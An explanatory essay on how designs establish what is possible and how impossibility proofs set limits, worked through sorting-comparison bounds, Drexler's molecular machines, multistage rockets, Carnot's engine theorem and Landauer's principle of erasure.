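# Exploratory engineering and proofs of impossibility: how each is argued and how each directs research

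## What it takes to show that something can or cannot be done

Exploratory engineering is the design and analysis of a system that nobody can yet build, done to learn what the known laws of physics permit. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who applied the method to molecular machinery, also calls it theoretical applied science. A no-go theorem, by contrast, proves that a goal contradicts a stated set of physical or mathematical assumptions, so nothing that satisfies those assumptions can reach it. A credible design attracts researchers to a problem, while a credible proof of impossibility sends them elsewhere. The two kinds of argument have conflicted over molecular manufacturing, spaceflight, the verification of computer programs and artificial intelligence.

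"Some design does this" is an existence claim, and one working example, called an existence proof, is enough to prove it. Birds, for example, prove that something heavier than air can fly. "No design does this" is a universal claim, which covers even designs that nobody has thought of yet. No number of failed attempts can prove it, though one success would refute it. To prove it, someone has to show that every design in the class shares a property that rules out the goal, or else go through the whole class case by case. Either method requires a boundary on the class. The systems inside that boundary, for which the theorem's assumptions hold, are the theorem's scope.

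### Four levels of possibility

Two people can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree on whether it is possible, because "possible" has several meanings. Some distillers sell pear brandy with a whole pear in the bottle, much wider than the bottle's neck, and this example can illustrate each meaning.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A whole pear inside a narrow-necked bottle is logically possible, but a pear wholly inside and wholly outside the bottle at once is not. Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the known laws of physics, whether or not anyone can make it. The bottled pear is also physically possible, since the body of the bottle has room for it. A pear that doubles its weight inside a sealed bottle is logically possible but physically impossible, because it would violate the conservation of mass.

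A result is reachable if it is physically possible and some sequence of steps leads to it from present tools. A whole ripe pear inside a narrow-necked bottle is reachable for a grower, who can fix the empty bottle over the young fruit and let the pear swell inside. It is not reachable for someone who starts in September with a ripe pear, a finished bottle and no means of cutting glass, because pushing the pear through the neck turns it to pulp. Physics permits the same final arrangement in both cases, but whether it is reachable depends on the starting point and the available steps.

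The last level is whether the thing is economically worthwhile. Getting a pear into a bottle is worthwhile for a distiller, who can charge extra for the curiosity, but not for a grocer who only wants to store pears and can use a crate.

Each level lies inside the one before, which determines what can be inferred from one to another. If physics forbids a thing, no sequence of steps and no budget will produce it. A single bottle of a product on a shop shelf is enough to show that the product is logically possible, physically possible and reachable. But showing that physics permits a thing does not show that anyone can reach it, and much of the dispute over exploratory engineering is about whether anyone can.

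### Demonstrated capability and ceiling

Most interesting questions are matters of degree, such as how strong, fast or cheap something can be. Exploratory engineering can establish a demonstrated capability, which is a level of performance that a particular design is shown to reach. The best possible performance is at least this good. An impossibility proof can establish a ceiling, which is a level that no system meeting stated conditions can exceed. Suppose one engine turns 40 percent of its heat into work, and thermodynamics forbids more than 60 percent to any engine running between the same two temperatures. The best possible engine then lies somewhere from 40 to 60 percent. A better design would raise the lower figure, and a stronger proof would reduce the upper one. If the two figures become equal, the question is settled. A demonstrated capability above the ceiling would mean that at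 least one of the arguments contains a mistake.

### Sorting by comparing pairs

Real engines are messy, but both numbers are exact for the task of putting *n* different weights in order with a balance that shows only which of two is heavier. The score is the number of weighings in the worst case, and fewer is better. A method that always finishes within *k* weighings establishes the demonstrated capability. A proof that every method sometimes needs at least *k* weighings establishes the ceiling on performance. Computer scientists call this ceiling a lower bound because it limits how small the number of weighings can be.

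Any such method corresponds to a tree. It starts with one comparison, branches on the result, and makes further comparisons on each branch until it reaches an answer. Exhibiting one tree of depth *k* proves that *k* comparisons are enough, while a lower bound must hold for every tree, as Cremer (2026) explains for a closely related problem in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons*.

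That sounds like a great deal of work, but sometimes a line of counting does it. There are *n*! possible orders of *n* weights (*n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*), and the method has to give a different answer for each. One comparison has two outcomes, so *k* comparisons can produce at most 2^*k* different records of results. If 2^*k* is smaller than *n*!, at least two orders produce the same record, and the method gets one of them wrong. Therefore

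2^*k* ≥ *n*!, or *k* ≥ log₂(*n*!), rounded up to a whole number.

No detail of any method enters the argument, which is why it binds methods that nobody has invented.

Five weights can be arranged in 5!, or 120, orders. Six comparisons give only 64 possible records and seven give 128, so no method can guarantee to sort the weights in fewer than seven. The obvious method inserts each weight in turn into a sorted row, starting from the middle of the row and halving the search each time. OpenDSA's *Optimal Sorting*, a chapter of an online university textbook, counts the comparisons this takes: one for the second weight, two each for the third and fourth, and three for the fifth. The total is eight, one more than the lower bound. The inefficiency is in the last insertion, because two comparisons are enough to place a weight in a row of three, but a row of four takes three.

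In 1959, Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method, now called merge insertion, that can sort five weights on a balance in seven comparisons. The first two comparisons are A against B and C against D, and the third is between the heavier weights from those pairs. If the weights are named so that A is lighter than B, C is lighter than D, and B is lighter than D, these comparisons give the sorted row A, B, D and show that C belongs somewhere below D. Inserting E into the row takes two more comparisons. At most three weights (A, B and perhaps E) are then below D, so placing C among them takes another two. The total of seven equals the theoretical minimum, so nobody needs to look for a method that uses fewer comparisons.

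There are 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders of twelve weights. This is more than 2^28 and less than 2^29, so sorting them takes at least 29 comparisons in the worst case. Merge insertion uses 30. For a few years nobody knew whether a better method could sort them in 29 or a better proof could show that 30 were necessary.

Mark Wells showed by computer that no method can guarantee to sort 12 items in 29 comparisons, so the minimum is 30. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, report that he ran the computation in 1964, that it took 60 hours, and that it was published in 1965. Sawato and Kasai, who later settled the case of 13 items with a computation of up to ten days, also credit Wells with the result for 12.

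A search of this kind has to account for every method, however inefficient. *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* (Peczarski, 2011) describes how. The program begins with the position in which nothing is known. From each position it tries every pair whose order is still open and checks both outcomes. If either outcome leaves more possible orders than the remaining comparisons could tell apart, the program discards that comparison, by the same counting argument as before. Otherwise it keeps the outcome that leaves more orders, since a method has to handle both and this one is likely to be harder. It treats positions that differ only in the names of the weights, or by a reversal of heavy and light, as a single position. For 12 weights and a limit of 29 comparisons, Peczarski's version has no positions left after the 23rd comparison. Wells reported that his ran out at the 24th, but this difference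 does not affect the conclusion.

The count of 29 was still a correct lower bound, but no method reaches it. The counting argument assumes that a comparison can split the remaining orders in whatever way is convenient, while comparing an actual pair of weights splits them only in the way that the earlier results allow. The share of available records that the orders fill is a poor guide to whether a budget of comparisons suffices. For 12 weights, the 12! orders fill 89 percent of the records, which leaves little slack for uneven splits. But by Stober and Weiß's figures, 11 weights with 26 comparisons and 16 weights with 45 both fill 59 percent, and the budget is enough for 11 weights but not for 16.

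| Weights | At least this many, by counting | Best known method | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 11 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 12 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| 16 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| 20 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 23 | 75 | 76 | 75 or 76 |
| 47 | 198 | 200 | 198, 199 or 200 |

Donald Knuth, author of the standard reference work on algorithms, conjectured that 16 weights could be sorted with 45 comparisons. Merge insertion needs 46, and he wrote of it, "There must be a way to improve upon this!" Peczarski used a few years of processor time without settling the question. Stober and Weiß then ran an 11-hour search and proved that 45 comparisons are not enough, so Knuth had expected a method that does not exist. The minimum for 23 weights is still unknown.

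These results hold only for methods that learn about the items by comparing pairs. A program that sorts whole numbers from a small range can put each number into a slot labelled with that number, without comparing any, so the bound does not apply to it. Lipton's *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* (2009) gives a much older example. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that some angles cannot be divided into three equal parts with a straight edge and a compass. The construction becomes possible if the straight edge has two marks on it or if a piece of string is allowed. Lipton argues that an impossibility proof is only as strong as its assumptions about what is allowed, and that readers should examine those assumptions more closely than they usually do.

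### Three things that are weaker than a proof

The lack of a known method, a record of failed attempts or a very high cost does not prove that something is impossible, though people often call it impossible for these reasons.

Failure to find a better method does not show that none exists. The sorting method merge insertion went unbeaten for twenty years after 1959, and it remained unclear whether it was optimal for every number of items. Then Glenn Manacher showed that better methods exist for infinitely many values of *n*. For 47 items, sorting groups of 5 and 42 separately and merging them saves one comparison. A more recent example is the problem of finding the 7th smallest of 16 items without sorting the rest. The best published method needed 30 comparisons, and a computer search had proved that at least 28 are necessary. In October 2026 Cremer produced a method that uses 28. Such a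 method had been possible all along, and nobody had had grounds for ruling out 28 or 29.

Repeated failure is some evidence of impossibility, but how much depends on how the search was done. Cremer's program at first explored each line of play to the bottom before trying another. It found a 29-comparison method for the 7th smallest in 17 minutes, then searched for a 28-comparison method for about 50 minutes without finding one. An observer might reasonably have begun to suspect that 28 was impossible, but the difficulty was in the order of the search. A different strategy, which could drop an unpromising line before fully refuting it, found a 28-comparison method in five seconds. Wells's computation was also, in a sense, a long string of failures, but it counts as a proof because his program came with an argument that it had left nothing out.

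The two results also differ in how much an outsider has to trust the search. Readers can accept Cremer's method without trusting the program that found it, because a separately written checker and Lean, a system for verifying formal proofs, both check the steps. The lower bound of 28 has no such compact certificate. Cremer takes the bound from the earlier search without rederiving it, and lists a proof by hand as an open problem.

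Long computing time is the weakest of the three grounds, because it changes with the tools. The computation that took Wells 60 hours took 152 milliseconds on Stober and Weiß's machine, which is more than a million times faster. The case of 15 weights took about 17,500 hours of processor time in 2004 and took them 17 minutes. A theorem can set a lasting limit on the work required, as the sorting bound does by giving a minimum number of comparisons for every method in its scope. The time a current method takes bears only on what is reachable or worthwhile at present.

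Only the weaker kinds of evidence are available for the neighbouring problem of finding the 8th smallest of 16 items. The answer is 28 or 29 comparisons, and Cremer has a method that uses 29. Three searches for a 28-comparison method, two of nearly two hours each and one of six hours, were inconclusive. Ruling out such a method by exhaustive search is beyond a desktop computer, since in Cremer's measurements the work needed for a refutation grew by a factor of roughly 100 to 300 with each added item. A lower bound on the number of possible endings cannot rule it out either, because one of the 29-comparison methods has only 248,381,440 endings, which is fewer than 2^28. Finding one 28-comparison method would settle the matter, but proving that 29 comparisons are necessary would take some other kind of argument.

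## The case for exploratory engineering

Ford and Johnson wrote down a method that sorts five weights in seven comparisons, which proved that it can be done. Drexler tries to settle questions about machines in the same way, by presenting a design. A reader can check every step of a sorting method on paper, but a machine also depends on how its materials behave, and engineers can't test a machine they can't build. Drexler answers that some machines are much easier to predict than others, so an engineer who only wants to know what is possible can stick to the predictable ones.

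Drexler's first paper on molecular machinery, published in 1981, proposed designing proteins as a first step towards machines that could position reactive molecules with atomic precision. He worked out such machines in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and in the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Appendix A of the book, on method, gives exploratory engineering the narrow aim of describing "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices." Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology quotes the passage in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. A lower bound in this sense is a demonstrated capability, whereas the lower bound in the sorting problem was a limit on performance.

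Exploratory engineering does not predict when its designs will be built. The computer scientist Nick Szabo insists on this in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), where he answers the common question of why nanotechnologists talk about their machines instead of building them. He replies that people who ask this mistake the work for product development. The work is meant to find out what can happen, and he expressly declines to say that it will. He compares it with theoretical computer science, which starts from an abstract model of a computer, works out which problems are easy, hard or impossible for it, and leaves the implementation to others. Theoretical applied science does the same kind of work but starts from well-tested physics.

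The comparison applies to only half of what computer science does. Szabo writes that the field determines what can be built "and what can't", but a design can only show that something can be built. Showing that something can't be built takes a proof of impossibility, like Wells's for 12 weights.

### Feynman's talk of 1959

At the end of 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", on how small we could make things. One of his examples, as The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) recounts, was writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. This requires shrinking each page to 1/25,000 of its size. A printed dot 0.2 millimetres wide would shrink to 8 nanometres, the width of about 30 atoms in a typical metal, which is enough to form the dot.

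He then supposed that the books were stored in code instead of as pictures of their pages. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit of information, he calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The allowance was generous, and his point would still have held if the cube had needed to be several times wider.

Feynman showed that there was room for small things, but he gave no design for making them and admitted that he had no clear idea of how to build or use tiny machines. He offered two prizes of $1,000, one for an electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch on any side and one for a page of text at 1/25,000 scale. Both were physically possible from the start, but The New Atlantis reports that he paid out the first prize about a year later, in 1960, and the second in 1985.

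### Drexler's rules

Drexler writes in *Radical Abundance* (2013) that conventional engineering aims at competitive products, while exploratory engineering "aims to provide confident knowledge" (quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*). A commercial engine has to beat other engines on weight, fuel or price, but an exploratory design doesn't have to compete, so the engineer can give up performance wherever that makes the analysis more reliable. Most of the rules of exploratory engineering are ways of making that trade.

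The engineer may use only mature, well-tested physics. A later theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed the old one, so a design that stays within the tested range does not depend on what physicists discover next. Bridges designed with Newton's mechanics, for example, remained sound after relativity replaced it. Szabo goes further and says that no new discovery would invalidate Drexler's designs. That is fair for the laws of physics, but a design also depends on facts about particular surfaces and reactions, and nobody has measured all of those.

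Szabo gives two examples of what this rule excludes. One is wormholes, because he considers the theory behind them too new. The other is a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because meteorologists had no proven theory for such forecasts in the 1960s and, he says, still had none in 1994. Anyone who counts on good long-range forecasts is therefore predicting a scientific discovery. Forecasters also cannot change the atmosphere, while an engineer who finds one mechanism hard to predict can choose another.

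In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler (2013) designs with stiff frameworks of strongly bonded atoms, similar to diamond, because their shapes are easier to predict than a protein's. A stiff framework can take few shapes, so the prediction holds even if the calculated forces are a little off. A protein is a flexible chain whose folded shape depends on a delicate balance of energies, so a small error in the model can give the wrong shape. Stiff frameworks are also among the hardest structures for chemists to make. Drexler accepts this because he wants to know whether the machine would work once built, but it means that the designs he can analyse with most confidence are some of the furthest from present tools.

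Appendix A, in the passages that Phoenix quotes, also has a rule for doubtful cases. Drexler rejects any device that lacks adequate support, not just those that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. That rules out every device that needs a material stronger than those known or described by accepted physical models. Elsewhere in science, an unproven idea remains an open question, but Drexler's rule excludes it. Some of the rejected devices would probably work, but leaving them out can only make the estimate of what is possible too low, which doesn't undermine a claim that at least this much is possible.

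The rest still depends on estimates, so the engineer leaves wide margins. If a beam's strength is uncertain by 30 percent, one designed for twice the expected load will hold.

The last rule is to prefer goals that can be reached in several ways. An engineer who cannot decide among five workable bearings is in a strong position, whereas a scientist with five competing theories does not yet know the answer. Diamond-like structures could be built if any one of the strategies examined in *Nanosystems* works: adding small groups of atoms step by step, laying down strands, or attaching larger clusters.

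Marvin Minsky, the pioneer of artificial intelligence who supervised Drexler's thesis, applies the same idea to reasoning in his foreword to *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). He compares long-range prediction to a tall, slender tower and recommends supporting each important step in several ways before starting the next. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 36 percent chance. If every step also has a second, equally reliable support that would be enough by itself, the chance for the whole rises to 95 percent. This gain depends on the supports being independent. Three ways of building a part are little better than one if the same faulty model of chemical forces makes all three look workable.

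### Reaching orbit on paper

Rocketry shows what the rules can achieve. A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards. Each small amount of exhaust adds a speed equal to the exhaust speed multiplied by the share of the rocket's current mass that it carries away. Adding up these contributions as the rocket gets lighter gives the rocket equation,

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where Δ*v* is the speed gained, *v*ₑ the exhaust speed, *m*₀ the mass at the start and *m*₁ the mass when the propellant has gone.

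Reaching low orbit takes a velocity change of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With exhaust at 3.0 kilometres per second, the rocket's starting mass must be e^(9.4/3.0), or about 23, times its final mass, so only 4.4 percent of the starting mass can reach orbit. If the tanks, engines and other structure make up 10 percent of a stage's mass without payload, a single-stage rocket cannot reach orbit even when it carries no payload. The equation gives a payload of minus 6 percent of the lift-off mass.

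If two stages instead add 4.7 kilometres per second each, each stage needs a mass ratio of only 4.8. In a 100-tonne rocket, the first stage weighs 87.9 tonnes, of which 8.8 are structure and 79.1 are propellant. Once that stage has burned its propellant and dropped away, 12.1 tonnes remain. The second stage burns 9.6 tonnes and discards 1.1 tonnes of structure, which leaves a payload of 1.46 tonnes, or about 1.5 percent of the original mass. The two-stage rocket succeeds with parts no better than those of the single-stage rocket because it drops dead weight halfway.

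The 10 percent is the least certain figure in the calculation, so the engineer should find out how the result changes if it is wrong. The table gives the payload as a share of lift-off mass when every stage adds the same speed.

| Stages | Structure 10% of each stage | Structure 15% | Structure 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

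Two stages are enough if the 10 percent figure is right, but an engineer who fears that the structure might weigh twice as much can add a third and still deliver something to orbit. The third stage adds engines to build and separations that can fail, but the conclusion that chemical rockets can reach orbit then no longer depends on very light tanks.

The failure of the single stage is a small no-go theorem with a narrow scope. It assumes exhaust at 3.0 kilometres per second and structure at 10 percent. With the same structure, exhaust faster than about 4.1 kilometres per second would leave room for a payload.

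Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), he calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen would produce fast enough exhaust for space travel and that gunpowder would not. A rocket's speed increases only with the logarithm of the ratio between its starting and final mass, so slow exhaust requires a very large starting mass. At an exhaust speed of 1.0 kilometre per second, every kilogram that reaches orbit, including the rocket's structure, would require 12 tonnes at lift-off. Tsiolkovsky did not publish his plan for multistage "rocket trains" until 1929, so the two-stage result was not part of his original case. The first rocket rose above 100 kilometres 41 years after his 1903 paper.

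In a 2009 post quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, Drexler uses early rocketry as a model for his own work. Nobody in the early twentieth century had the skills or the metalworking to build a large space rocket. But engineers understood the physics of propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure reasonably well, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

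Epoch AI's second example of a success is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. He made it about 19 years before anyone did this reliably. The geometry is as simple as the rocket equation. A satellite above the equator stays over one spot if its orbit takes a day, which requires an altitude of about 35,800 kilometres. At that height it has a line of sight to 163 degrees of the equator, so covering the full circle takes three satellites, because two would leave gaps.

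Epoch AI wants studies of this kind that make their assumptions about AI workers explicit, and it admits that it picked these examples to make its point. Nobody has compiled a full list, which would also include designs that came to nothing. The rocket and satellite examples therefore show that the method can work, but not how often.

### What margins can replace

Engineers usually test prototypes because they work close to a limit. If they trim an aircraft wing to within 2 percent of the minimum weight, they have to know its strength to within 2 percent, and calculations are seldom that accurate. But a rough calculation is enough to show that a wing designed to be twice as strong as necessary will hold, even if its exact strength remains unknown. A wide margin can therefore replace a prototype test.

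A safety margin works only for quantities the designer has thought to calculate. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could withstand the steady push of much stronger winds than the one that destroyed it in 1940. Its deck began to twist, and the wind amplified the twisting until the deck tore apart. The designers had not analysed that motion, so their margin against the steady push did not help. A test can reveal such an effect even when nobody is looking for it.

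Szabo says that long before anyone has the capital to build a machine, computer simulation can show with reasonable confidence that it would work. A simulation is better than a list of separate calculations because it can reveal consequences of the physics that its programmers did not foresee, but it cannot reveal the effects of physics they left out. Neither a margin nor a simulation of the finished machine shows how to make the first one.

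### Holding a molecule in place

Unlike a rocket, a molecular machine at room temperature can fail because thermal motion jolts a molecule into the wrong position. Drexler therefore requires an energy barrier between the intended position and a wrong one, typically of more than 50 *k*_B*T*, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature, and their product sets the scale of thermal energy. At room temperature *k*_B*T* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the barrier is typically more than about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

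The requirement sets a minimum stiffness. Moving a part on a spring of stiffness *k* a distance *x* out of place takes an energy of ½*kx*². Suppose an error occurs if the part moves 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. Setting ½*kx*² equal to 50 *k*_B*T* gives a stiffness of 41 newtons per metre. A single carbon–carbon bond has a stretching stiffness of several hundred newtons per metre, so a stiff framework could plausibly meet the requirement, although a long arm bends far more easily than one bond stretches. At 41 newtons per metre, the typical thermal displacement is 0.01 nanometres, a tenth of the distance that would cause an error.

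The chance that any one jolt gets over the barrier is roughly e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 in 10²². Molecular vibrations provide about 10¹³ jolts a second, so a single part would make one error in about 16 years, but a machine with a billion such parts would make about two errors a second. Increasing the stiffness by 40 percent raises the barrier to 70 *k*_B*T* and reduces the rate for the whole machine to one error in about eight years.

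The exponential also means that a modest loss of stiffness greatly raises the error rate. If the true stiffness is 20 percent lower than the engineer calculated, the barrier falls to 40 *k*_B*T* and a single part goes wrong every six or seven hours instead of every 16 years. So a margin that would be ample for a bridge can be thin for a molecular machine. Drexler can answer that a much larger margin requires only moderately more stiffness. That is a good answer if thermal motion is the only source of error. But extra stiffness would not protect a part from a stray molecule that reacts with it, and critics have long disputed whether Drexler's analysis covers all failures of that kind.

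Drexler uses the same approach to estimate the output of a whole factory. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), the capabilities he claims at the start of the book include more than a million molecular operations per second for each device and the assembly of a kilogram of product in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. That time limit is cautious, since it is nearly three times as long as the factory he goes on to describe would need. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that this factory takes about an hour to turn small organic molecules into a product of about a kilogram, through ten stages of ever larger machines.

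A rough calculation shows how much margin there is. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation places one atom and each device performs a million operations a second, placing them all in 10,000 seconds takes 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Drexler's design for a molecular arm has about 4 million atoms, so 5 × 10¹⁵ arms would weigh 0.4 grams. The rest of a one-kilogram factory could weigh more than 2,000 times as much as its arms, or the arms could be hundreds of times slower than Drexler supposes and the larger number needed would still fit.

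The arms could not be a million times slower. Rintamaki suspects that such an arm would place atoms only as fast as a scanning probe microscope, which moves them with a sharp tip. At one operation a second, the arms alone would weigh 400 kilograms. A commenter on his review objects that the microscope is slow because of its large moving parts, which a molecular arm would not have. The factory's output therefore depends much more on the speed of a single arm than on the details of the other stages, and a laboratory testing Drexler's claim would do well to start with that speed.

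### Why a design gives no dates

Even a perfect design would not establish when anyone could build it. The economist Robin Hanson makes this objection in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. He admires *Nanosystems*, thinks that little in it is likely to be very wrong, and agrees that physics permits manufacturing far beyond today's. But he points out that Drexler's results are equally consistent with getting there after a few more centuries of progress at the present rate, or after millennia at a tenth of it. In 2013 he guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book and had one to three centuries to go. Drexler sometimes writes as if the change could come suddenly, but Hanson finds no argument for this in the engineering.

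Drexler is right about that. He chooses designs because they are easy to analyse, so they show little about how hard they are to reach. Estimating a date takes other information, such as which intermediate tools are possible and whether anyone would pay for them.

Szabo saw the second problem in 1994. He credits Tim May with pointing out a "product desert" between present technology and molecular manufacturing, where no intermediate product would earn enough to pay for the next. To look for ways across such deserts, he wrote what he called exploratory business plans, which project costs and cash flows for technologies that do not exist yet. He was not looking for investors, although people wished him luck in finding them. In one plan, for mining gold on Mars, he assumed that the planet has ores as rich as those of prehistoric Earth.

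## The case for limits drawn from physics

Drexler has to defend a design part by part, and a critic can attack its bearings, its arms or the chemistry at their tips. An argument from a physical limit does not depend on the parts. It shows that a certain level of performance would break a law that every machine obeys, so it applies to existing machines, unbuilt designs and machines that nobody has thought of yet. The counting argument for sorting works in the same way, but it applies only to methods that sort by comparing pairs of items. Physicists have found limits that apply to every heat engine or every computer.

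In 1881 John Gamgee offered the United States Navy a ship's engine that would need no coal. Seawater would boil liquid ammonia, which boils at −33 °C, and the vapour would push a piston. Gamgee expected the vapour to cool as it expanded, turn back into liquid and return to the boiler. The design did not violate the conservation of energy, because the engine would have drawn its energy from the sea's heat. To reject it on its details, an examiner would have had to study the valves and the behaviour of cold ammonia, then repeat the work for a similar engine that used carbon dioxide. But an argument that the French engineer Sadi Carnot published in 1824 rules out every engine of this kind. An engine that turns heat into work must release part of the heat somewhere colder, and Gamgee's design included no colder place to release it.

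Machines like Gamgee's are a form of perpetual motion. The United States Patent Office ordinarily accepts a design on paper as evidence, but it asks for a working model when an inventor claims perpetual motion.

### Carnot's engine

Inventors had been improving the steam engine for more than a century before Carnot. Asimov Press' *Limit Thinking* points out that they could not have known how far their engines fell short, because nobody had yet asked how efficient an engine could be in principle. Carnot asked this, and also whether air or some other substance would work better than steam. He could not test every substance, so he considered only what all heat engines share: a hot body, a cold body and heat that passes from one to the other. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's resulting book with creating thermodynamics.

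The proof uses a reversible engine, one that a tiny change can make run backwards. Suppose such an engine takes 800 joules of heat from the hot body, does 500 joules of work and releases 300 joules to the cold body. When it runs backwards, it works as a refrigerator, using 500 joules of work to draw 300 joules from the cold body and deliver 800 to the hot one.

Now suppose an inventor has a better engine, which does 500 joules of work with only 700 joules of heat and releases 200. If the better engine drives the reversible one backwards, the hot body loses 700 joules and gains 800, while the cold body gains 200 and loses 300. The reversible engine uses up all the work, so the only result is that 100 joules have moved from the cold body to the hot one. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, and nobody has ever seen it happen. Therefore the better engine cannot exist, whatever it is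 made of.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Heat Engines* gives the same proof using two engines that take equal amounts of heat from the hot body. The better engine does more work than the other needs to run in reverse, and the surplus work comes entirely from the heat of the cold body. Gamgee hoped to get such work from the heat of the sea.

The argument also applies to two reversible engines. Neither can beat the other, so all reversible engines have the same efficiency between the same two temperatures, and it is enough to calculate it for one that is easy to analyse. The usual choice is a cylinder of ideal gas. The gas first expands from volume *V*₁ to *V*₂ at the hot temperature *T*ₕ, and takes in heat *Q*ₕ. It then expands to *V*₃ without exchanging heat, which cools it to *T*꜀. Next the piston compresses it to *V*₄ at *T*꜀, and it gives out heat *Q*꜀. A last compression without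 heat exchange returns it to *V*₁ and *T*ₕ. For *n* moles of gas, with *R* the gas constant, the two amounts of heat are

*Q*ₕ = *nRT*ₕ ln(*V*₂/*V*₁) and *Q*꜀ = *nRT*꜀ ln(*V*₃/*V*₄).

In the two steps without heat exchange, the change of temperature fixes the change of volume. Both steps run between the same temperatures, so *V*₃/*V*₂ equals *V*₄/*V*₁ and the two logarithms are equal. The work done is the difference between the heat taken in and the heat given out, so the efficiency is

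1 − *Q*꜀/*Q*ₕ = 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ.

Physics Today's *Thermodynamics in finite time* gives the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work as one minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, both in kelvins. An engine running between 800 and 300 kelvins can turn at most 62.5 percent of its heat into work, or 500 joules out of 800. In Gamgee's engine the two temperatures are the same, so the limit is zero.

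Carnot did not have this formula, and he believed that heat was a fluid which passed through the engine undiminished, like water through a mill. The conservation of energy was unknown in his day. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Carnot's Argument (Cryptic passage in Feynman Lectures v. 1)*, Feynman nevertheless judged his arguments valid and added that Rudolf Clausius later found a simpler derivation. The conclusion still held after physicists completely changed their view of heat, because the proof assumes only that nobody can get work, or make heat flow from cold to hot, without some other change.

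Norton objects that the idea of a reversible process contradicts itself, because every state in the process must be in perfect balance, and a system in perfect balance does not change. No real engine is reversible, but the proof does not need one that is. If engineers can build engines within one percent of reversibility, the same argument rules out any engine that beats them by much more than one percent, and running the engines more slowly shrinks that margin.

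An engine could reach the Carnot limit only by running infinitely slowly, because heat flows at a useful rate only across a temperature difference, and this flow wastes some of the work the heat could have done. In a simple model where heat flows in proportion to the temperature difference, an engine delivers the most power at an efficiency of 1 − √(*T*꜀/*T*ₕ), which is 39 percent for 800 and 300 kelvins. A power station that runs at 39 percent between these temperatures may still be a good one, even though the Carnot limit is 62.5 percent.

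The limit helps engineers decide whether to try to improve an engine. In an example from MIT News, improving an engine that is 35 percent efficient may not be worthwhile if the limit is 50 percent, but there is a lot of room for improvement if the limit is 80 percent. Engineers can also try to raise the limit itself. Changing the working fluid has no effect on it, but a hotter source at 1,200 kelvins raises it from 62.5 to 75 percent, which is a good reason to spend money on turbine blades that survive the heat. The theorem does not apply to a fuel cell, because a fuel cell turns chemical energy into electricity without first turning it all into heat.

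### Erasing a bit

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that a computer at temperature *T* must give off at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of energy as heat in every logical operation. At 300 kelvins that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM corrected the guess by tying this minimum to the loss of a bit of information. A computer does not have to lose a bit in every operation.

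A single molecule in a box divided by a partition shows where the figure comes from. The molecule represents 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0, whatever its value was. One way to do this is to remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *k*_B*T*/*V*, so halving the volume slowly takes *k*_B*T* ln 2 of work, all of which leaves the box as heat.

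That gives the energy used by one method. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) explains Landauer's argument, which covers the other methods too. The laws of motion never take two different microscopic states to the same later state, but erasure takes two logical states, 0 and 1, to one. The difference between them therefore has to survive somewhere else, and if no other bit holds it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules. For an unknown bit, this raises the molecules' entropy by at least *k*_B ln 2, which at temperature *T* means at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat. The argument uses no fact about transistors, so it applies equally to gears and enzymes.

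Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid this energy loss. An ordinary AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs, and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, which don't change. Applying the gate again undoes the step. Bennett proved that a machine can do any deterministic computation in reversible steps if it may keep a copy of its input. It computes the answer, copies it to a blank register and then runs backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything.

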